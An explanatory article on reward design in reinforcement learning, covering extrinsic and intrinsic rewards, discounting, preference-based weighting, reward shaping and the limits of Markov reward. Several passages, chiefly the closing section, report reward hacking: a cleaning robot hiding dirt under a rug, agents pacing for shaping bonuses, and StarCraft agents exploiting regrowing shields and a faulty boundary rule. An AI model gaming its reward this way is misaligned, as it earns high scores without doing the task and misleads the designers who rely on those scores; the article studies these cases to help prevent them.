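# Reward design in reinforcement learning: extrinsic rewards, intrinsic rewards and agents without a user-defined goal

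## Rewards, goals and the two kinds of reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, without being shown the right move. A learning algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that led to high scores more likely. The method has produced strong players of backgammon and Go, and developers use it to turn language models into assistants and to improve the models' reasoning.

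The reward is a number, and the rule that produces it is the reward function. The learning algorithm has no other measure of success, so the reward function largely determines what the program will learn. Usually the rule scores progress on a task, for example with a point for winning or a penalty for crashing. This is called an extrinsic reward, or a task reward. A designer can also create an intrinsic reward by writing a rule that doesn't refer to any task, such as one that rewards the program whenever something happens that it failed to predict.

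### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

The learning program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. For example, the agent might control a robot that carries parcels around a warehouse. At each step the agent receives the state, which here describes where the robot is and whether it is holding a parcel. The agent then picks an action, such as moving one square north. The environment moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and learning means changing the policy. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the environment determines the states, the actions and what follows from each action, but the task designer has to design the reward function.

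A good policy does not simply grab the largest reward on the next step, because a small sacrifice now may bring more later. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones usually counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1.

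Suppose the parcel robot needs three steps to make a delivery. The first two moves cost 1 each, for energy, and the delivery pays 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the return at the start is

$$G_0 = -1 + 0.9 \times (-1) + 0.81 \times 10 = 6.2$$

If the robot could instead drop the parcel in a nearby bin, collect a reward of 4 at once and stop, delivery would be better, with a return of 6.2 against 4. With $\gamma = 0.5$, however, delivery is worth only $-1 - 0.5 + 2.5 = 1$, so using the bin is better. The change in discount alone reverses which option is better, since the reward function is the same in both cases.

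In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives two reasons for discounting. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, provided the individual rewards are bounded. It also favours reaching rewards sooner. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. As a rule of thumb, the agent looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, so a robot that acts ten times a second with $\gamma = 0.95$ has a horizon of roughly two seconds. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts.

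Chance usually plays some part in what happens, so algorithms work with an average. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,G_t \mid s_t = s, \pi\,]$$

Murphy illustrates the effect of the discount factor $\gamma$ with a short corridor that gives a reward of 1 at one end and 0 everywhere else. With $\gamma = 0$, only the step into the goal has any value. With $\gamma = 1$, stepping away from the goal in the middle of the corridor has the same value as stepping towards it, because the agent can still turn round and reach the goal later. Setting $\gamma = 0.9$ makes the shortest path the best one.

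The reward function sets the rewards, while the agent has to learn values, which are predictions of future rewards, from experience. Many algorithms also treat a rise in predicted value as a learning signal, so a clever early move in backgammon can earn credit long before the game is won. Psychologists describe a similar effect called secondary reward, in which a bell that has often preceded food becomes rewarding itself. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, warns against confusing this with intrinsic reward. A reward for novelty counts directly toward the agent's total reward, just as the 10 for a delivery does, and does not depend on novelty having come to predict some later reward.

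Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that maximising a sum of numbers can capture everything people mean by a goal. Murphy answers that this depends on what one means by goals and purposes. In practice, this dispute matters less than the fact that the user's goal and the agent's reward function agree only if the designer makes them agree.

### Where the two kinds of reward come from

In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek distinguish the two kinds of reward by the purpose of the reward function. An extrinsic reward comes from a function written for a particular problem, such as playing backgammon or dispatching elevators. An intrinsic reward comes from a function meant to help with a wide class of problems, for example by encouraging efficient exploration or the building of accurate models. Such a function typically draws on the agent's own experience,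 including what it has seen before, what it predicted and what it can bring about. A reward for unpredicted events can stay the same when the problem changes from backgammon to chess, whereas an extrinsic reward function would have to be rewritten.

The terms "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" come from psychology. In the 1940s and early 1950s, Clark Hull's influential theory traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, either directly or through learned association. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at a mechanical puzzle and learn to unlatch it without a mistake, though they got no food or water for it. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, lists other findings that are hard to reconcile with Hull's theory. Hungry rats would sometimes rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and would cross an electrified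 grid to reach a new one. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window.

A defender of Hull could reply that food had followed exploration often enough to make exploring pleasant by association. Barto gives two reasons why most psychologists rejected this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much time to learn the association. Also, a reward learned by association loses its power unless the original reward keeps following it, but the chance to explore keeps motivating without that support. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan chronicled the evidence for intrinsic motivation in 1985. They later defined it as doing an activity for the satisfaction that the activity itself gives, and not for some "separable consequence" (quoted in Oudeyer and Kaplan, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*).

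Jürgen Schmidhuber programmed a form of curiosity in 1991, but the explicit link between intrinsic motivation and reinforcement learning came from two papers by Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez, one from a 2004 conference and one that later authors often date to 2005. In the second, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004), they objected to handcrafting a new reward function for every problem. They saw no reason why a machine should need a new motivational system for each new problem, since an animal does not.

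Their demonstration used a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey cried out only if the room was dark, the music was on and the bell rang, which took a sequence of fourteen actions. When the light or sound in the room changed, the agent received an intrinsic reward in proportion to its error in predicting the change. After encountering a new effect a few times, the agent produced it repeatedly. With practice its predictions improved, the reward shrank, and it moved on to something else. It also stored each effect as a reusable skill, so it could use skills such as switching the light and starting the music as steps towards making the monkey cry out.

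### Location, task and change

A reward is extrinsic if it depends on a task and intrinsic if it does not. Discussions of intrinsic reward often confuse this distinction with where the reward is computed, or with whether the same event keeps earning the same reward as the agent learns.

Whether a reward comes from inside or outside the agent does not distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic rewards, although the word "intrinsic" suggests it should. In the standard diagram of reinforcement learning, a "critic" in the environment sends the agent its reward, so every reward looks external. But the agent in that diagram is only the learning component of an animal or robot. An animal's reward signals arise in its brain, even when the cause is a pat on the head. Barto and Şimşek therefore redrew the diagram with the critic inside the organism, and accepted that in this picture all reward is intrinsic.

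Oudeyer and Kaplan make the same point with the example of a child doing homework. A child who works to avoid punishment by their parents has an external, extrinsic motive. A child who works because good marks will lead to a dream job has an internal motive, since nobody else is applying pressure, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. The motive is intrinsic only if the child works because they enjoy the problems.

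Whether a motivation changes over time is a separate question. Oudeyer and Kaplan call a motivation "adaptive" if the same situation can be interesting at one stage of development and dull at another, and "fixed" if it cannot. The playroom reward is adaptive. They also describe intrinsic rewards that depend only on how the current sensor readings relate to one another, with no memory of what the agent has learned, and these are typically fixed. The following example applies all three questions to a parcel robot.

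| Reward | Where the computation happens | Tied to a task? | Does learning change the reward for the same event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor scores each delivery | Outside the robot | Yes | No |
| An on-board sensor registers each delivery | Inside | Yes | No |
| High battery charge | Inside | Yes, the standing task of staying charged | No |
| Events the robot failed to predict | Inside | No | Yes, it shrinks |
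| Current sensor readings that vary together | Inside | No | No |

A reward for keeping a robot's battery charged is hard to classify. Barto describes systems that monitor power or fuel level and generate a reward signal when a shortage is relieved. Such a reward could be called intrinsic because it comes from inside the robot and its formula stays the same whatever task a user sets later, so in that respect it is goal-independent. Oudeyer and Kaplan do not call it intrinsic, because the formula depends on what the reading means. Someone had to decide that this channel measures energy and that energy is good to have. They treat a search for surprising situations, whatever they are, as a typical intrinsic motivation and a search for food as a typical non-intrinsic one. Baldassarre likewise classifies the pursuit of material resources as extrinsic.

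Their interpretation seems better, and a small change to the robot's reward shows why. If the robot is rewarded for high charge, it will learn to visit the charging station. If it is instead rewarded for battery readings it has rarely seen, it may well run its battery flat to get the reading for an empty one. The sensor and the location are the same in both cases, but only the formula for high charge contains a preference about how the world should be.

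The battery example also shows that a reward can rise and fall without being adaptive. Baldassarre observes that extrinsic motivations, such as hunger, tend to fade when the animal or robot has what it needs and return when it runs short. Motivations based on acquiring knowledge tend to fade permanently once the agent has the knowledge, unless it forgets it.

Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023) combine the questions in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*. They characterise extrinsic reward as the output of a static function that does not depend on the agent's previous experience, which makes change over time part of the definition. This test is useful for rewards based on novelty or surprise, but it would classify the reward in the last row of the table as extrinsic, although that reward serves no task. Barto came to doubt that there is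 a clean line between the two kinds and placed them on a continuum. For most rewards that people program, asking whether the formula encodes a task still gives a clear enough answer.

### What the designer still decides

A designer can use a task reward alone, an intrinsic reward alone, or both. The usual way to use both is to add them:

$$r = r_{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r_{\text{int}}$$

The mixing weight $\beta$ sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. Yu and colleagues instead weight the intrinsic reward by $\lambda$ and the task reward by $1-\lambda$, so a single setting covers all three situations. The agent receives only the task reward at $\lambda = 0$, only the intrinsic reward at $\lambda = 1$, and a mixture in between.

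Reinforcement learning usually relies on a task reward alone, which works when the agent comes across rewards often enough to learn from them. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* is a standard test for cases where rewards are too rare. The player scores only on finding an object or reaching the exit of a room, and an agent that acts more or less at random almost never does either.

Adding an intrinsic reward gives such an agent something to learn from in the meantime. But Barto and Şimşek note that the sum of the two rewards defines a new problem, and the agent may pursue the intrinsic reward and neglect the task. They suggest making the intrinsic reward transient, so that the agent is eventually solving the original problem again.

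An agent with only an intrinsic reward learns before anyone gives it a task. One advantage, according to *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types*, is that this reduces the handcrafting and tuning that task rewards require. Any benefit from this learning comes later, which makes it hard to measure. Baldassarre describes a robotics competition that addresses this problem with two phases. In the first, a simulated arm interacts with some objects without any external goal or reward. In the second, the organisers ask it to recreate particular arrangements of those objects and score how well it does.

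People describe this last situation as learning without a user-defined goal. The user doesn't set a goal, but someone still chooses the reward formula. In the playroom, Chentanez and colleagues built in the assumption that changes in light and sound were interesting. This assumption was independent of any specific task, as they intended, but it left out other changes to the room. Pushing a block to a new square, for example, gave the agent no reward by itself. If they had chosen movement instead of sound, the agent would presumably have learned different skills.

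More abstract formulas leave similar decisions open. Oudeyer and Kaplan require that an intrinsic measure not depend on what the sensor channels mean, but they allow it to cover only some of the channels, and somebody has to choose them. For example, a robot rewarded for novelty in its camera image has reason to look around, but if the same formula covers only the joints of its arm, the robot has reason to wave its arm, which it can do while facing a wall.

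## Writing a reward for a task

A person might describe a task as "drive me to the airport, safely", but the learning algorithm needs a number at every step. Most designers produce that number by guessing a formula, training an agent and revising. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a more orderly procedure that turns the description into a weighted sum of quantities the agent's software can measure.

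### From objectives to weights

The designer lists everything the agent ought to do, then asks why each item matters, and keeps asking until there is no more basic reason to give. Shi and Knox use a self-driving car as their example. Avoiding traffic and construction saves time. Avoiding tolls and choosing fuel-efficient routes saves money. Driving safely and smoothly means fewer collisions and less discomfort for the passenger. The six wishes reduce to four fundamental objectives. By asking these questions, the designer also avoids the mistake of rewarding the car for avoiding traffic, which would penalise it for taking a busy road that was quicker.

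Discomfort can't be measured directly, so the designer next picks measurable outcomes to stand in for the objectives. Shi and Knox suggest trip duration, trip cost, a passenger's satisfaction score and, for collisions, peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). If an objective has no measurable stand-in, they split it into more concrete parts. If a measurement isn't available during training, as with a passenger's opinion in a simulator, they use one of its causes instead. If the agent could game a measure, they add others, so that doing well on all of them would require something close to the intended behaviour.

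By now the list is probably too long, and some items overlap. A crash involves violent deceleration, so a reward that penalises both crashes and peak deceleration penalises one event twice, which makes both weights misleading. To remove overlaps, Shi and Knox draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and assign every quantity a cost of measurement. A quantity is covered if the reward includes it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of its direct causes are covered. An algorithm then finds the selection with the lowest total cost that covers everything the designer cares about. For example, if passenger satisfaction depends only on jerk and trip duration, both of which the car can measure, the designer can drop the passenger survey.

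This works only if the graph is right. If passengers also dislike passing close to cyclists, dropping the survey loses that information. The step is also in tension with Knox's rule in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*: "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." Low jerk is one way to satisfy a passenger. Where measuring satisfaction itself is practical, a designer has good reason to keep that measurement.

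Suppose the designer of a very simple driving agent has to weight two quantities, crashes and kilometres of progress along the route. The reward is for progress because a car rewarded for any distance could drive in circles. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how trips rank, so only the ratio of the two weights matters. The designer can therefore set the reward for a kilometre of progress to 1 and choose only $c$, the number of kilometres that a crash cancels out.

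Shi and Knox find such weights by asking the designer to choose between invented trajectories, much like a game of "would you rather". Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the lists of measured quantities for two trajectories and $w$ the list of weights. If the designer prefers A to B, then

$$w \cdot (x_A - x_B) \geq 0$$

The weights that satisfy this inequality all lie on one side of a plane through the origin, so each answer slices off part of the space of possible weights. With one unknown, the slicing is just a matter of halving an interval. Say $c$ lies somewhere between 0 and 320:

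| Would you rather stay parked, or drive this far and then crash? | Answer | Remaining range for $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 160 km | Drive | 0 to 160 |
| 80 km | Stay parked | 80 to 160 |
| 120 km | Drive | 80 to 120 |

The designer takes the middle of what is left, and the reward is +1 per kilometre and −100 for a crash. (I.e. a crash costs as much as 100 kilometres earn. Few real passengers would give the answers in this table, which is one reason to test a reward after writing it.)

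With more quantities, the remaining region is a many-sided cone, and each new question cuts through a point near its centre. The number of questions grows a little faster than the number of weights, and only with the logarithm of the precision required. Either answer leaves some weights possible, so the designer's answers can never contradict one another. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that if the designer answers even the first question wrongly, the method rules out the right weights and no later answer will reveal the mistake. Their paper proves results about the method's efficiency but reports no trial with human designers, so it is hard to say how much such mistakes matter in practice.

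### Steps, endings and the discount

The procedure so far scores whole trips, but a reinforcement learning agent receives its reward step by step. Knox recommends looking for a per-step version of each outcome that sums to its value for the whole trajectory. Distance and time both add up this way. With a reward of −1 per step until the car reaches the goal, the return is minus the travel time. In a game with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. Peak acceleration does not add up over steps, and although the designer could penalize the car whenever it sets a new peak, the state would then have to include the highest acceleration so far.

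The designer must also decide what ends an episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. If a crash ends it, the car loses 100 points and the reward for every kilometre it would have driven afterwards. This can further deter crashing, but ending the episode can also encourage it. Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 2 per minute to hurry the car along. A three-hour trip of 150 km now returns $150 - 360 = -210$, while crashing in the first minute returns about −100, so the agent does better by crashing. Knox gives the general rule that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is always harmless, but adding a constant to every step is safe only if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, which they don't when arriving or crashing ends the episode.

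A discount factor can cause a similar problem, because it shrinks a distant penalty. Suppose a car acts ten times a second and sets off at 100 km/h towards a crash one minute away. Without a discount, its return is $1.7 - 100 = -98.3$, where 1.7 is the reward for distance and 100 is the crash penalty. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the distance reward is worth 0.28 and the crash penalty shrinks to 0.24, so the total is slightly positive and the trip ranks above staying parked. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the total is about −54. The discounted penalty grows as the crash approaches, when the car may still be able to brake, so discounting is most harmful where an early choice makes a later disaster unavoidable.

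Knox advises leaving the discount out of the definition of any task that has an end. The learning algorithm may still need one, since a lower $\gamma$ makes learning more stable. In the deep reinforcement learning papers Knox has seen, $\gamma$ is usually 0.99 or less. This discount is a setting of the algorithm, and the designer should still judge the results by the undiscounted return.

### Where a task reward can come from

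Shi and Knox have a person choose the reward's terms and use preferences to set the weights. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) divides the field along similar lines, into methods that compose a reward from chosen parts and methods that model one from demonstrations, preferences or language. Roy finds no universal solution, and the choice of method depends mostly on what people can state, recognise or check.

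A hand-written formula suits a task whose success can be measured by a few quantities that a program can read, such as distance, energy or score. The formula takes little compute, and anyone can inspect it. The hard part is deciding how much reward or penalty to assign to each outcome. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier remark about household robots, that it is difficult to put a sensible dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

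Often people know a good result when they see one but couldn't write down the formula, as with a graceful backflip or a helpful answer to a question. Here developers can learn a model of the reward. They show people pairs of results, ask which is better, and train a neural network to score results so that its scores predict the answers. The usual assumption is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

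where $R$ is the network's score. A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of being preferred. Because the answers are only probable, a few inconsistent ones do no great harm, whereas a single wrong answer in Shi and Knox's procedure removes the right weights for good. The price is that someone has to collect many comparisons, and that the model is trustworthy only for results like the ones people judged. As the policy changes, it can move outside that range and find results that the model overrates.

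The language-model literature calls a reward from an automatic check a verifiable reward. Such rewards suit problems where checking is much easier than solving, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. An automatic check is practical to run millions of times and doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but the reward reflects only what the check measures. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a simulated cleaning robot whose sensor counted the squares that did not look dirty. Covering dirt with a rug raised the count as much as removing the dirt did, and the trained agent used the rug. Earning reward in unwanted ways like this is called reward hacking.

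Developers can also ask a language model to write the reward function as code. They give it a description of the task and a list of the simulator's variables, train an agent with the resulting reward, and then give the model a summary of the training so it can revise the code. This suits simulated robots, where the variables have readable names and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Like a hand-written reward, the result is a formula that needs sensible values for its terms, but people can read it before using it. Language can also define a reward without code. Murphy gives the example of MineCLIP, a reward for the video game *Minecraft* that comes from a model scoring how well a video of the play matches a written instruction.

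### Sparse and dense rewards

Whatever the source of the reward, the designer has to decide how often it should give the agent feedback. A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, for example 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. It is comparatively easy to get right because it depends only on the outcome, which leaves the agent free to find its own method.

An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal can need a lot of experience to learn. Until it first reaches the goal, every policy it tries earns zero, so the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring one policy to another. If success takes ten correct moves in a row with four options each time, random behaviour succeeds about once in a million attempts ($4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$). *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem. It appears even in tiny environments. Osei's robot operated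 in a room of 25 squares, four of them dirty, and Osei judged that random exploration would find too little reward there within a practical amount of training.

A dense reward is nonzero at most steps, so the agent can learn from nearly everything it does. This helps only if the rewards indicate which way the goal lies. A reward of −1 per step until the goal is nonzero throughout, but it is the same whichever way the agent moves. To provide a sense of direction, the designer has to assign values to intermediate behaviour as well as to the outcome, and the agent can exploit any error in those values to collect reward.

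Adding such guidance is called reward shaping, and it is common. Knox describes a review of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, 13 of which used it, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or keeping away from other vehicles. Both are usually good driving, but a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pedestrian loses reward for it. The reviewers examined eight of the shaped reward functions in full, and none of the eight papers explicitly separated the hints from the true reward. Knox recommends writing a reward that states the task correctly without hints, then putting any hints in a second function. The designer can then plot both returns during training. If the return with hints rises while the true return falls, the hints are leading the agent away from the task.

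Here is how a reasonable-looking hint goes wrong. An agent stands five squares from a goal that pays 1 and ends the episode, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. To help, the designer pays 0.1 for every step towards the goal, with no penalty for stepping back. The agent can step forward, step back and step forward again for ever, collecting 0.1 on every second step:

$$0.1 \times (1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 5.0$$

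Walking straight to the goal earns about 1.45, including the hints, but the best policy is to walk back and forth and never arrive. Similarly, in a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, a simulated cyclist that received a bonus for riding towards its goal learned to ride in loops.

Knox considers penalising steps in the wrong direction instead, with a reward of 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other, and calls this misaligned too. The agent learns to minimise wrong moves, which minimises travel time only if the designer knows which moves are wrong. If the goal moves, or the designer has misjudged the shortest route, the agent learns to make moves that the designer wrongly treated as correct.

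### Potential-based shaping

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) names three properties that a designed reward should have. It should be informative enough to speed up learning, interpretable to people, and invariant, meaning that the hints don't change the best policy. The naive hint is informative and interpretable, but it isn't invariant. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of hint that is invariant.

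The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. On moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives its normal reward plus

$$F = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Potential-based shaping is like rewarding an agent for gaining height on a hill. The agent gains reward as it climbs and loses the same amount on the way down, so walking in a circle earns it no net reward.

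Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the calculation for an episode that visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. The discounted sum of the hints is

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \gamma^{N-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_{N-1})\big]$$

The first bracket contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so these cancel. The same happens to every potential in between, and the sum telescopes to

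$$\gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The term $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the start state, so the agent's actions cannot change it. The other term goes to zero if the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. In that case, every policy's return from a given start state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

If the episode does end, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains, and it depends on where the agent finished. Grześ illustrates the problem with an example in which one terminal state gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and another gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and entering the second is worth $100 + 10\gamma$, so for any $\gamma$ above about 0.1 the agent goes to the wrong one. Grześ had earlier suggested omitting the shaping reward on the last step,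 but a designer could create the same imbalance one step before the end. Setting $\Phi(s_N) = 0$ for whatever state the episode ends in solves the problem.

This also applies to an episode that stops at a time limit, if the learning algorithm treats the last state as having no future. That state must then have a potential of zero in that episode, but can keep its ordinary potential in others. Knox advises against treating the last state this way when time simply ran out, and recommends that the algorithm include the state's estimated value instead. The calculation then continues past the cut-off, so the state should keep its ordinary potential.

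For the agent that starts five squares from its goal, the potential could be −0.1 times the distance to the goal, which makes it zero at the goal, as required. A step forward from the start now earns 0.104, and stepping back to the start earns −0.095.

| Hint | Return for walking straight to the goal | Return for pacing for ever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0 |
| 0.1 per step towards the goal | 1.45 | 5.03 |
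| Potential of −0.1 × distance | 1.46 | 0.50 |

With the potential, both returns are higher than with no hint by 0.50, which is exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the return for walking to the goal is still 0.96 higher than the other. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any hint without this form changes the best policy for some environment and task reward. Another kind of hint may work for a designer who knows the environment well, but there is no general guarantee that it will preserve the best policy.

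The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how soon the agent will find it. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. In an environment without chance, every best action would then earn exactly 0 and every other action less, so the agent could choose well by looking one step ahead. But a designer who knew those values would not need to train an agent. Adamczyk and colleagues use the agent's own current estimate of the values as the potential, so the designer doesn't have to invent one. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for algorithms that store a separate value estimate for each state and action, using a fixed potential has the same effect as adding it to the initial estimates.

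*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares potential-based hints with ordinary ones for a humanoid robot learning to walk. The potential-based hints sped up learning only marginally, but they were much less sensitive to changes in their scale, which makes them easier to tune. Potential-based hints also preserve any flaws in the underlying reward. Osei guided the cleaning robot with a potential based on distance, which helped it learn a policy that satisfied the sensor without delivering any dirt to the bin.

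### What a single number cannot express

All of this assumes that some reward function expresses what the designer wants. Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that one always exists, and two papers have since made that claim precise enough to check.

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through reward alone. The reward has to be Markov, meaning it depends on the current step but not on earlier ones. Alice can specify her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. Abel and colleagues found tasks of each type that no Markov reward can express. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable as long as the agent sticks to it. If the state is only the agent's position, the reward for a step north cannot depend on whether the previous step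 was also north.

A smaller case shows why. A robot visits two doors in turn and decides whether to leave each one open or shut. The user wants exactly one of them open, and the state records only which door the robot is facing. Let $f$ be what the choice at the first door adds to the return and $g$ what the choice at the second door adds. Both acceptable policies should achieve the maximum return $M$:

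$$f_{\text{open}} + g_{\text{shut}} = M, \qquad f_{\text{shut}} + g_{\text{open}} = M$$

Add the two equations and regroup the terms:

$$(f_{\text{open}} + g_{\text{open}}) + (f_{\text{shut}} + g_{\text{shut}}) = 2M$$

Neither bracket can exceed $M$, so both must equal it. Leaving both doors open, or both shut, is therefore exactly as good as what the user asked for. An easy fix is to record in the state what the robot did at the first door, so that the reward at the second door can depend on it.

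Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides, for any finite environment, whether some reward expresses a given set of acceptable policies. It treats the rewards as unknowns, requires the acceptable policies to have equal value, and requires each of them to beat every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. Standard linear programming then either finds such a reward or shows that there is none. They ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible. The share of inexpressible sets grew as the policies in a set became less alike. Random sets are not a sample of what people want, so these figures don't measure how often a real designer will run into the problem. More practically, a task may be expressible in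 each of two environments even though no single reward works in both.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, begin from preferences about what happens, including gambles over what happens, and leave policies out of the definition of a goal. They prove that a Markov reward and a discount can represent such preferences if and only if five conditions hold, and they provide a computer-checkable version of the proof. Four of the conditions come from the classical theory of rational choice:

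- **Completeness:** for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** preferences do not run in circles.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which one is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, concerns time. Putting the same step in front of two histories must scale the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step. When all five hold, the value $u$ of a history that begins with step $t$ and continues as $h$ is

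$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here the discount can vary from step to step, and a discount of 0 marks the end of an episode. The preferences determine both the discount and the crash penalty, so the designer can't pick either for convenience.

In the driving example, suppose the designer believes that no distance justifies any risk of a crash. This preference violates the continuity condition, so no finite penalty can express it. Even with a reward of −1,000,000 for a crash, a 10 km trip with a crash risk of 1 in 200,000 has an expected return of $10 - 5 = 5$, which is higher than the return from staying parked. A larger penalty lowers the crash risk that is acceptable for a given distance, but never to zero.

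A designer might instead want as much distance as possible while the crash risk stays at or below 1%. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such a limit can violate independence. To adapt their argument to driving, suppose that fast driving has a crash risk of 2% and slow driving has none. Slow driving is better because fast driving breaks the limit. But if a coin is tossed each morning and the car stays parked on heads, fast driving on the remaining days has an overall risk of 1%. That is within the limit, and fast driving covers more distance, so it is now better. No single reward function reproduces this reversal.

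Completeness is the condition people are most likely to dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can represent only goals whose parts are comparable and share a common measure. Bowling and colleagues discuss an airport taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A designer may have no view on how many minutes of delay a given energy saving is worth, but the reward function will still contain a figure for it.

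*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a reward with several dimensions can pick out any set of deterministic policies, including sets that no single-number reward can. Bowling and colleagues reply that the extra power comes from giving up at least one of their conditions. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared many ways of stating a goal, including multiple rewards and temporal logic formulas. They found none that was both more expressive than all the others and easy to optimise with current methods.

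It helps a designer to distinguish goals that need memory from goals that allow no trade-offs. The two doors and the constant direction are goals that need memory, and adding a little history to the state solves the problem. Extra state does not help with a hard limit on risk. A designer who wants such a limit does better to state it as a separate constraint, and use an algorithm that enforces constraints, than to keep increasing the crash penalty.

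## Testing and revising a task reward

Designers often don't notice a mistake in a reward function until an agent has learned from it. The result is usually reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high return through behaviour the designer did not want. DeepMind (2020) calls this "specification gaming" and attributes it to how the task was specified, since an algorithm that finds an unexpected route to high reward is working as designed. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, think both names unfairly blame the agent.

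Calling behaviour reward hacking because the designer "did not want" it is a loose standard, and researchers sometimes need a stricter one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a definition from earlier work that starts with a reference policy, such as a driving program that already behaves acceptably. The written reward correlates with the true reward in the situations this policy reaches. Reward hacking has occurred if training on the written reward produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy. Strange behaviour alone therefore does not count. The danger lies in situations that the reference policy never reaches, because the correlation may not hold there.

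### Flawed scores and leaky environments

An agent can hack a reward because the score measures the wrong thing, or because the environment allows a way to score that the designer didn't intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from the researchers involved, including examples of both kinds from one benchmark. The benchmark uses the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with a separate agent controlling each unit in a small army.

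The benchmark's designers wanted agents to win, but rewarded them for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units regrow their shields by design, so the agents learned to leave those units alive, wait for the shields to recover and attack again.

In other runs the researchers left out the extra reward for damage. The rewards rose, and training seemed to be going well until someone watched the agents play. The agents had learned to run out of the area where the software let them control their units. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought competently. The score was reasonable, but the boundary rule was faulty, so the researchers changed it.

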